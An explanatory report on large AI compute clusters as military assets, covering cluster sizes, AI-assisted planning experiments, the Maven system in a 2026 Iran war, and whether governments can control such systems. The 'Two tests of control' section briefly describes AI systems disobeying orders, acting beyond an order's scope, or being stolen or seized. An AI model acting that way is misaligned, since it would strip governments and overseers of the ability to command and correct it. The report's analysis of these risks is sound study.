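# Large AI Computing Resources as a Military Asset, and Whether Governments Can Control Them

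## What is large-scale AI compute, and what does it mean for a government to control it?

Large-scale AI compute is the computing power that companies and governments concentrate in very large data centres to train and run artificial intelligence. The biggest of these sites hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and need as much electricity as a city. Governments have begun to treat them as strategic assets because they expect that AI systems running there could help to plan campaigns, simulate wars and speed up work on weapons and cyber operations. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) describes a growing consensus in many capitals that the leading nation in advanced AI will gain powerful military and intelligence capabilities. She also argues that controlling compute is one of the best ways for a state to influence AI, because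 chips are physical goods from a narrow supply chain, whereas algorithms and know-how spread easily. However, possessing the chips does not guarantee command of the AI system that runs on them.

### Chips, clusters and their size

AI chips do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most of these chips developed from graphics processors. Nvidia is the best-known maker, and Google and Amazon design their own. Fast network links join many chips into a cluster that works as one machine.

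A cluster does two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, software repeatedly feeds a model text and other data, measures the error in its output, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other chips. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Training one of the most capable models (a "frontier" model) can tie up a large cluster for months. Inference is easier to divide among chips, since many copies of a model can work on separate questions. A military staff would mainly use inference. To simulate ten thousand variants of a plan in one night, it would need the chips that night, even if training had ended long before.

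Engineers measure a cluster's size by the operations it can perform per second, by its chips, or by its electrical power. As chips differ, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", one unit being the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100. Power usually means IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs, without cooling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, lists these as the five largest by IT power:

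| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Data centers rank differently by power than by computing capacity. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, so a government that counted only megawatts would misjudge what a rival could do with that power. The figures are also rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking from early November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. The estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the true order of first and second place could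 be reversed.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is one such site. Land clearing began in February 2025. By June 2026 the site had about 946 MW of IT power, and the company had installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to get electricity quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile from August, put the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion and its speed at about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, counting operations on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying speed by time gives the most computation a training run can use. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the August cluster could have performed at most 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations in a run of that length. Real runs perform fewer, because chips spend some of the time waiting for data and for one another.

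### How compute differs from a missile or a warship

Unlike a missile, which has one job, a cluster runs whatever program its operator loads. The chips that answer office workers' questions in the morning could run war simulations in the afternoon. Whole sites already change users by contract. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 for all the capacity of SpaceXAI's older Memphis site. If the software is ready, stopping one job and starting another takes hours at most. Secret military work takes longer to move in because it needs cleared staff, guarded buildings and separate networks, so a government that has not prepared these beforehand should not count on switching that quickly.

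Unlike warships, which navies own, all five sites in the table belong to companies, and the company that owns the chips is often not the one that owns the model. Amazon owns New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses it. Colossus 2 had three users in August: Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself. Where the owners differ, a government that wanted to command an AI system would have to deal with at least two firms, each of which could interrupt the service.

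Compute also ages quickly compared with a warship, which serves for decades. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace holds, in two years today's largest site will have about a tenth of the capacity of whichever site is then the largest. Newer chips also displace older ones. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the H100, the chip behind the standard unit of compute, had dropped below ten per cent of Nvidia's AI revenue.

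The old cluster, though, mostly just falls behind newer ones. Its chips still work, and better algorithms let them do more. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves roughly every eight months. A state with a three-year-old cluster can do things with it that no one could do when the state bought the machines. Whether this is enough depends on whether the military value comes from having a certain capability or from having more of it than a rival.

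### Strategic assets and strategic planning

Armed forces divide their decisions into three levels. Strategic decisions cover the aims of a war, which campaigns to fight and in what order, and what forces the state should build over the years. Operational decisions turn a campaign into a sequence of movements, battles and supply. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as which aircraft should intercept which bomber. The levels overlap, and many staffs treat the detailed design of a campaign as operational. An AI system's success at tactics is weak evidence that it would be good at strategy, because an engagement yields a result in minutes and resembles thousands of others, while a state chooses its war aims rarely and may learn only years later whether it chose well.

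States have bought computers as strategic assets more often than they have used them to make strategy. The first major case was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence network that the United States began after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949. Radars sent data over telephone lines to command centres, where computers combined the signals into one picture of the sky and calculated how best to use aircraft and missiles against an attack. The computers weighed 250 tons, and each centre had two complete machines so that one could take over from the other. The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) lists 22 command centres that each drew 3 MW. Together they drew 66 MW, about 5% of the capacity of the AI data centre Colossus 2.

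The same source puts SAGE's cost at $8 billion in 1964 dollars, and the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts it at over $10 billion. According to *The SAGE Story*, published by MITRE, the engineering organisation that grew out of the project, SAGE took more money and people than the Manhattan Project. When the network became fully operational in 1963, the main threat had already shifted from bombers to missiles, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes. Parts of the network nevertheless ran into the 1980s.

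SAGE gave the government leverage over its supplier that it would struggle to get today. IBM built the computers and, by its own account, drew 80 per cent of its computing revenue from the project between 1952 and 1955, so it depended heavily on the government's business. The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were similarly important customers for the makers of supercomputers. They bought many of the fastest machines of their day, first to design warheads and later, after the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, to judge by simulation whether the ageing stockpile would still work.

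The closest forerunner of present policy is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 1983. Congress worried most about Japan, whose government had announced a "Fifth Generation" computer programme aimed at AI, and the money came from the Reagan administration's arms build-up against the Soviet Union. The founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), called for a broad base of "machine intelligence" and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. To show why existing computers were inadequate, it described a radar that was supposed to track every aircraft in view. When four aircraft approached together and then split in four directions, the radar's computer locked onto the middle of the group and lost them all. The fix was simple, but programmers had to write it at home and send it out to the field, which took several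 days.

Despite the programme's name, the three applications that DARPA chose as showcases were at or near the tactical level: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for an aircraft-carrier group. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, puts the programme's spending at just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The programme did not achieve machine intelligence, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules, never became the general tool that the rest of the plan depended on, and computer vision could not reliably interpret a scene from camera data. The programme ended without announcement in June 1993.

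It did produce useful results. The navy got two working systems for planning and analysis, speech recognition met or beat its targets, and a logistics program called DART was said to have repaid all the AI spending through its use in the 1991 Gulf War. The United States also widened its lead over Japan in AI, though Roland and Shiman also credit many other programmes and note the view that Japan had chosen the wrong approach anyway.

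Their explanation is that the components never connected into a system. In 1993, Congress's auditors had made the narrower complaint that DARPA had put too much into hardware while the software was still too primitive to use it. The comparison with today has limits, since DARPA hoped for machines that ran ten billion instructions per second and Colossus 2 performs about two hundred billion times as many (simpler) operations. Modern AI has also delivered much of the speech and vision capability that the programme promised. But the auditors' point still applies, because a state can buy the machines and still lack the military capability it bought them for.

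### Two tests of control

A government can have a capable system without controlling it. The clearest terms for describing this control come from nuclear command. Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be always available, even after a surprise attack, but never used by accident or without authority. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, explain that this "always/never dilemma" is hard because many measures that serve one goal endanger the other. Strategists use "positive control" to mean that the system acts on every lawful order, and "negative control" to mean that it never acts without one.

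A command system can keep weapons usable after the leader is killed and still fail to prevent their unauthorised use. From Eisenhower's presidency to Ford's, up to seven senior American commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons under conditions the president had set in advance, so an enemy could not disarm the country by killing the president. But each commander had to hold everything needed to give a valid order. Feaver and Geers reason that he could therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. Arceneaux, a political scientist, adds that delegating such authority early in a crisis endangers stability between the rival states.

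The reverse case is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until the capital sends a code. The lock stops a rogue officer from using the weapon, but it also stops a loyal crew if an attack destroys the capital before the code is sent.

Both cases have counterparts in AI. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with software tools and little human input. If copies of an agent at many bases have standing authority to defend military networks, they will keep working when they lose contact with headquarters, but they may also retaliate for an attack that never happened. A planning system that runs in one data centre, and only when two officials enter their keys, will do little without permission, but it will stop working entirely if someone cuts the cable.

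The analogy with warheads is imperfect because negative control is harder for AI. A warhead does nothing without an order, and the forbidden act is easy to name. An AI agent ordered to defend a network chooses among countless actions, most of which nobody listed beforehand. "Never without an order" therefore has to mean "never outside the scope of the order", and people can disagree about the scope. DARPA met an early form of this problem in its 1983 plan, which called for machines that could adapt to the unforeseen but acknowledged that commanders worried about autonomous systems during the transition from peace to war, when the rules of engagement may change quickly.

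The word "lawful" matters in both tests too. Feaver and Geers treat civilian control as a third demand on nuclear forces, alongside "always" and "never", because a weapon that works perfectly does not help the state if the wrong person controls it. For a commissioning government, the one that orders or pays for an AI system and claims authority over its use, control can fail in four ways. The company that built or hosts the system may refuse to let the government use it for a lawful purpose. The system may disobey, by not following orders or by acting without them. A foreign power may steal the weights and run its own copy, or tamper with the original so that it fails or serves someone else. A domestic faction of officers, officials or company insiders may seize the means of giving the system orders, with no right to command it.

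Guarding against one of these dangers can make another worse. A switch that lets the company shut the system down protects against a faction that has taken the system over, but the company can also use the switch to refuse an elected government.

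## What could a very large AI cluster add to military planning?

How much a government would lose by losing control of an AI system depends on what the system can do for it. A large cluster can run many copies of a model at once. In military planning, these copies could write and compare courses of action (the candidate plans a commander chooses from), play the enemy's side against them, and combine intelligence reports. They could also search software for flaws and speed up weapons research, which would change the means available to planners. The number of copies is fairly easy to estimate, but the quality of their plans is much harder to judge.

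### How chips become planners

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Three numbers give a rough count of the planners that a cluster can run:

parallel planners = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second one planner needs

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for the last two. It considers 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips, all running Kimi K2.6, an open model somewhat behind the best of its time. Together, the chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on how much text the model must read for each answer. Epoch AI assumed that users would accept no speed below 35 tokens per second. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 such chips.

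| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second per chip | Parallel planners |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 17 million |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 5 million |
| 128,000 | 150 | 420,000 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to a military staff, because a planner needs orders, maps, stock lists and intelligence reports in view. Capacity falls steeply in that row because a chip must fetch more data from memory for each user. For every new token, the chip fetches the model's weights once for all its current users, but it also fetches a stored record of what each user's copy has read. Users with different documents cannot share that record, so a chip can serve fewer planners as the records get longer.

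Generating answers faster also reduces the number of planners a cluster can support. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI chips, measured another model, DeepSeek R1, at several speeds. When each user's speed rose from 93 to 231 tokens per second, total output per chip fell from about 11,500 to about 1,000 tokens per second. A staff that needed answers two and a half times faster would therefore have about a twenty-eighth as many planners, since each would also use more of the output. The same benchmarks imply that 100,000 of these chips would draw around 200 MW, about a sixth of the power of Colossus 2.

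A "planner" here is one running copy of a model, which may do more or less work than a staff officer. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* equates a working day to about 240,000 tokens based on the speed of human thought, or to between 0.8 and 8 million based on GPT-5's token use on software tasks. A copy that writes 35 tokens per second around the clock produces about 3 million a day, so the 420,000 planners in the bottom row would together do the equivalent of between 160,000 and 5.3 million working days each day. These conversions apply only to tasks the model can do, which may not include designing a campaign.

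### Drafting plans and playing the enemy

A human staff usually works up only a few courses of action because each takes many hours of officers' time. Developers have built experimental systems such as COA-GPT to write these plans automatically. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, sees a real gain in tempo and a lighter load on commanders, but warns against relying too much on numerical scores to compare the plans.

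Drafting plans alone does not require a giant cluster. At 35 tokens per second, an AI planner writes a million tokens in about eight hours, enough for a long plan and the reasoning behind it. Based on the figures in the bottom row, about 24 chips could produce a hundred such drafts in one night.

Working out the enemy's replies takes far more computing power. If each side has ten options at every step, there are 100 possible sequences after two steps and 100,000 after five. If each chip can examine one sequence a night, the 100,000-chip cluster could be used to plan five steps ahead overnight, and a cluster ten times larger would add only one more step. Cutting the options worth considering from ten to three would extend the original cluster's range to ten steps. Getting better at discarding bad options early would therefore extend planning further than adding chips.

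Even a gradual increase in how far ahead a system can plan could produce a sudden jump in what one side can do. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), defines a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably evaluate consequences. Some operations contain traps, where an attractive move turns out badly only several steps later. If a trap closes at the sixth step, a side that sees six steps ahead can set it for an opponent that sees only five.

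Planning several moves ahead reliably is difficult in war because planners have to guess how the enemy will respond, whereas a chess program can calculate exactly where each move leads. If each guess is right 70 per cent of the time, a chain of six is right only about 12 per cent of the time. Planners can reduce this problem by looking for plans that hold up against many enemy responses, which is a good use for a large cluster.

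That search also depends on how the software scores outcomes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues experimented with automated planning of air missions for a RAND study, *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*. They warned that the choice of scoring formula can change an AI system's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly. For example, a formula that penalises aircraft losses too lightly will favour raids that lose many aircraft. The researchers also noted that developers have to trade a simulator's speed against its accuracy. More compute does not correct a bad simulator, and a longer search may simply find more plans that win by exploiting its errors.

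### Intelligence, software flaws and weapons research

Intelligence services collect more images, intercepted messages and public records than their analysts can read. Copies of a model could read all of it and look for connections between reports that no single analyst sees together. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI might also infer secrets that no one has leaked, though they leave open how well this will work. It might estimate what a cabinet decided in private from patterns in its members' behaviour, or rediscover a technique that weapons scientists have kept secret.

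The same tools also help the side that is hiding. An essay on nuclear deterrence from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, discusses the fear that AI could locate missile submarines by combining faint traces such as wakes and small changes in water temperature. The essay predicts that the hiders will adapt, for instance by using underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature. A lead could be brief and hard for either side to measure while it lasts.

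A large cluster is especially well suited to finding software flaws. A copy of the model reads part of a program, guesses where a fault lies, writes an input meant to trigger it, and runs the program. If the program crashes or grants access it should have refused, the guess was right. Thousands of copies can work on different parts at once, and a wrong guess wastes only some chip time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, although he sees some hope that defence could keep up. Amodei heads Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in how powerful people believe AI to be. Military planners also can't be sure that an attack that works on a test copy will work on the enemy's system, which may run a different version.

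A large cluster's use in weapons research could matter more than any plan it produces. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made about a century of progress at the old pace, and navies would still be putting new submarines to sea that were designed with that pace in mind. Researchers are already looking for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make it more practical to detect a submarine's metal hull by its magnetism. AI has shown promise in that search, but no one has confirmed a breakthrough.

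It is also unknown whether ten times the compute would bring discoveries decisively faster. Pruet and colleagues quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who fear that AI could slow science by helping researchers get better predictions from wrong theories, and so keep those theories longer. Even a correct design has to go through laboratories, test ranges and factories, and extra chips can only partly speed up that work.

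### Why more plans do not mean better plans

Suppose that each draft plan independently has a 2 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that at least one of a hundred drafts is sound is then 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, which seems a strong argument for a big cluster.

But the staff still has to find a sound plan among the drafts. Suppose a checker, human or machine, approves 90 per cent of sound plans and 10 per cent of unsound ones. On average, the hundred drafts include 2 sound plans and 98 unsound ones, so the checker approves 1.8 sound plans and 9.8 unsound ones. An approved plan is then only about 15 per cent likely to be sound. Writing ten thousand drafts would produce a hundred times as many approved plans, but each would still have the same chance of being sound.

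A stricter checker would help far more. If it passed only one unsound plan in a thousand, an approved plan would be about 95 per cent likely to be sound. Running an attack program against its target provides this kind of check. A computer can also quickly check parts of a military plan, such as whether the fuel will last and whether two convoys need the same bridge at the same hour. In engineering, simulation rules out many bad designs before anyone pays for a prototype. But there is no similar way to check whether a blockade will make a government negotiate.

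Denzel (2026) makes a similar point from experience in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. He is a Marine Corps planner at the headquarters of US Forces Japan, where the staff used language models to help design a campaign. The most important decisions there are which objective to put first and which risks to accept, and no one can prove them correct in advance. A model can write a balanced, coherent plan that avoids these choices, and a busy staff may accept it because it looks finished.

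Compute therefore helps most with code, cyber operations and some engineering, where people can check answers easily, and least with judgements that only a war would test. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI progress has so far favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers. In February 2026 they estimated that the AI chips in the United States could generate several times as much text in a day as all the books in history contain. Yet this capacity had not fundamentally changed national power, either because the models were not good enough or because no one had found a way to use so much text to that end.

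The 87 per cent figure was also too high, because copies of one model do not fail independently. If the model completely misreads 96 of every hundred strategic problems, and half of its drafts are sound on the other four, each draft still has on average a 2 per cent chance of being sound. But a hundred drafts of a plan for one problem would include a sound one only about 4 per cent of the time, because every copy misreads the same 96 problems. Copies used as checkers can share errors too. A second, independent check with the same error rates would raise an approved plan's chance of being sound from 15 to about 62 per cent, but a second copy that repeated the first one's errors would add nothing.

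A staff can get more independence by using models from different developers, or by having officers look for flaws in the plans. The models that Denzel's colleagues used kept drafting tidy accounts of the headquarters' purpose, and each account failed in a different place. The planners concluded from these failures that the command had three separate roles, and they advised the commander to accept that.

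A model's errors become more dangerous when a whole army depends on it. The US Army wants junior commanders to decide for themselves how to carry out their orders, a practice it calls mission command. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the concern that if commanders at every level consult the same AI, the army will have centralised its decisions after all, and in an imperfect model. An enemy who learned what the model tends to recommend could then anticipate the actions of many units at once.

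### What computing cannot supply

Soldiers call the uncertainty of battle the "fog of war". *The Fog of AI War* (Csernatoni, 2026) calls it irreducible and notes that military innovators have been promising to lift it for two centuries. Some of it comes from hidden facts, such as the position of a tank brigade, and better sensors and more computing can reveal many of those. The rest concerns things that have not happened yet. If an enemy leader has not decided whether to escalate, no amount of analysis can uncover the decision.

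The enemy also plants false evidence. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both used large numbers of decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Combining several sensors normally exposes a fake, but if a decoy fools all of them, their agreement makes analysts more confident in a false conclusion. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that AI will make such deception more elaborate, for example by inserting fake images into a satellite feed.

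An opponent also changes his behaviour once he suspects the plan. If he knows that a computer will recommend the best landing beach, he can mine that beach. The attacker may then do better on the second-best beach, unless the opponent has anticipated that too. A larger cluster can compute more steps of this reasoning, but it cannot stop the opponent from adapting, and he may have a cluster of his own.

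A leader's motives are also hard to simulate. Two writers for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argue that shame, fear, honour and memory shape strategy and do not appear in surveillance feeds or probability tables. Language models learn something about these motives from speeches, memoirs and histories. That may help them describe a country's political culture, but it is much less useful for predicting what one frightened leader will do on a particular night.

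Physical constraints also limit what better planning can achieve. A ship that makes 20 knots needs about twelve days to cross 11,000 kilometres of ocean. If a campaign needs 900 missiles and the magazines hold 400, a planner can choose better targets or recommend a smaller campaign, but cannot supply the other 500. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, advises the American military to look for ways to use AI in support of mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. A planning cluster could contribute to all of these, but mass, for example, also requires large numbers of weapons.

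### Could scale still produce superhuman strategy?

People who expect AI to produce superhuman strategy can accept much of this. Human commanders also decide without proof, on bad information and against opponents who adapt, and an AI system would only have to do it better. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could serve a state as a "virtual Bismarck". He writes that if one country's military owned such a system and others had nothing comparable, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. He also expects the system to design better drones and speed up their manufacture, so the shortages that limit a plan this year might matter less later.

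AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its compute. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects the arrival of AI beyond human ability to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally. He reasons that once a system can produce one original doctoral thesis, its owner can make a thousand copies of the system and use the new knowledge to improve it. Both arguments assume that the copies are already better than people at the work. Reviewers can also check theses and research results in a way that they cannot check a theory of how a war will end.

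*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) makes the most categorical objection. It argues that command requires abduction, which means reasoning from a few puzzling facts to the explanation that best fits them. For example, a commander who finds a bridge unguarded must decide whether the enemy has fled, blundered or laid an ambush. Machine learning relies on induction, which means generalising from many past cases, and the paper argues that more data or computing power cannot turn induction into abduction.

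The claim now looks too strong. Today's language models readily propose explanations for puzzling facts, whatever we call the process inside them, and could list all three explanations for the bridge. Choosing the right one and knowing how far to trust that choice are harder. That part of the objection still holds, although it also applies to human generals.

Much therefore depends on whether the skill models gain on checkable problems carries over to strategy. Pruet and colleagues give some reason to think it might. Models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, and some now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Forecasting is the closest of these to strategy, and forecasts can be checked against what happens. But a forecaster can learn from hundreds of results a year, while a state has few results to learn from and never finds out how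 the plans it rejected would have turned out.

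## How well have AI systems planned in exercises, simulations and war?

Armed forces have only recently begun to compare AI planners with their own staffs. The evidence comes from a few experiments, some simulated crises, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the experiments, software drafted plans for short tactical tasks much faster than people did, and the best software made fewer errors than they did. In the war, AI helped headquarters handle more information in less time, but there is little evidence on whether it led to better decisions. Hardly any of the evidence concerns strategy.

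### Tactical planning against the clock

The US Air Force made the most direct comparison in its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It held three in Las Vegas in 2025, each on a decision battle managers face. Battle managers are the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2025) describes the first, in April, when American and Canadian crews spent two weeks with programmers building trial software. The Air Force later claimed that this software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

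The second experiment, DASH 2, was about choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools for it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, which is 400 times as fast. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 answers to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than a crew could read.

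Accounts differ on how good the AI plans were. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, said the software was about as accurate as people. But a general on the programme told reporters that some of the plans would not have worked, and that it took expertise to spot subtle errors such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. Both accounts may be right, since human plans contain errors too. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent, so quality can depend heavily on a detail that developers find only by testing.

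In DASH 3, in September, the teams had to write whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable ("viable and tactically valid"). The American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable.

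That comparison is between the best of seven tools and the human teams as a whole. If luck affected the scores, the highest of the seven would overstate even that tool's ability. Henley gives no scores for the other six tools and does not say how many plans the Air Force graded. An Air Force lieutenant who took part called some of the AI output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

The organisers also deliberately put the people at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that they wanted to take the crews beyond their normal training and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had one hour, about 20 pages of new briefing documents, and unclassified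 stand-ins for the networks and data they normally use. Many forgot or misremembered details, but the best software did not. The gap might be much smaller on familiar tasks.

The winning tool also had help from its developers, who had put the spreadsheets in order and converted the written guidance into a form the software could process. The one-minute figure appears to exclude this work. In a war, much of the data would arrive late, incomplete or contradictory.

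"Workable" is also a limited standard, covering matters such as fuel, timing and routes that graders can check. The published accounts describe people judging the plans but don't mention an enemy trying to defeat them. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves.

Even doing this task much faster might matter little to a headquarters as a whole. In the Air Force's scheme, writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute. If every step took 19 minutes, cutting one of them to a minute would shorten the whole process from 247 minutes to 229. Developers could build tools for the other steps, but Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

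DASH 3 is still better evidence than most, because people and machines worked on the same problems from the same briefing. It supports the claim that AI can draft tactical options quickly when the data are in order. In a later experiment, the Air Force began to move towards harder problems. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund on giving crews ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer, but reports no figures on speed or quality. The lack of a perfect answer makes such problems closer to strategy, but also harder to grade.

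### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

In the war with Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a Pentagon contract worth $1.3 billion. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display. It then sorts possible targets, suggests weapons and assembles strike packages (the aircraft, weapons and support for an attack). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in dispute over the terms of this use.

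Official claims about Maven mostly concern speed. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The Washington Post reported that Maven had generated hundreds of the strike coordinates. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly and that people decided what to attack and when.

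These figures do not show how much Maven contributed. The number of targets a force can hit in a day depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, and on the target lists planners drew up before the war. Isolating Maven's effect would require knowing how many sound targets the same headquarters could have prepared without it, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Information about Maven's accuracy is also scarce. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. At that rate, staff would have to check its identifications before anyone fired. The rate probably varies with the weather, the sensor and the kind of object. It also measures how well the software recognises things, so it is weak evidence of how well it plans. Like the speed claims, the figure comes from the Pentagon, so there is almost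 no independent evidence of Maven's performance.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to at least 168, and most of the dead were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's compound until a wall, built between 2013 and 2016, separated the two.

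American intelligence databases still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* retells a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to officials who knew the inquiry's findings, an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

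Few people dispute that the record was out of date, but they disagree about how far AI contributed to the strike. In March, former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because they had fed Maven outdated data. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes a later Bloomberg report in which officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. The Bloomberg report said there was no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault.

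These accounts are compatible. If a database lists a school as a military base, software that ranks the entries will treat the school as a base. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site. But a staff using the same database without Maven might have chosen it too. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. This suggests that a useful automatic check was possible, and that the version of Maven in use in February either lacked one or performed it badly.

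Speed may have mattered more than any single recommendation. The officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. If 40 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, they can spend almost two and a half hours on each of 200 targets, but only 29 minutes on each of 1,000. Software that finds targets faster therefore reduces the scrutiny each one gets, unless the headquarters also adds reviewers or improves its checks.

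In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding does not establish what part AI played. Most public information about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials. Some of them may have reason to blame the software, and Palantir has reason to blame the data.

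### The Chinese cargo ship

AI also played a part in a mistake that could have started a fight with China. Every published account of it is based on one CNN report of 18 September 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to CNN, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

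Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives CNN's account in more detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public information with intercepted signals from classified databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely, found the error and stopped the operation.

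The chatbot does not seem to have invented the manifest. The analyst already had information about it, and the software drew the wrong conclusion about what the goods were. Some retellings make the error sound cruder. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination and says that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". A wrong inference from a real manifest is harder to catch than an invented manifest, which a suspicious officer can expose by asking for the original. To catch the wrong inference, he has to know what the listed goods are for.

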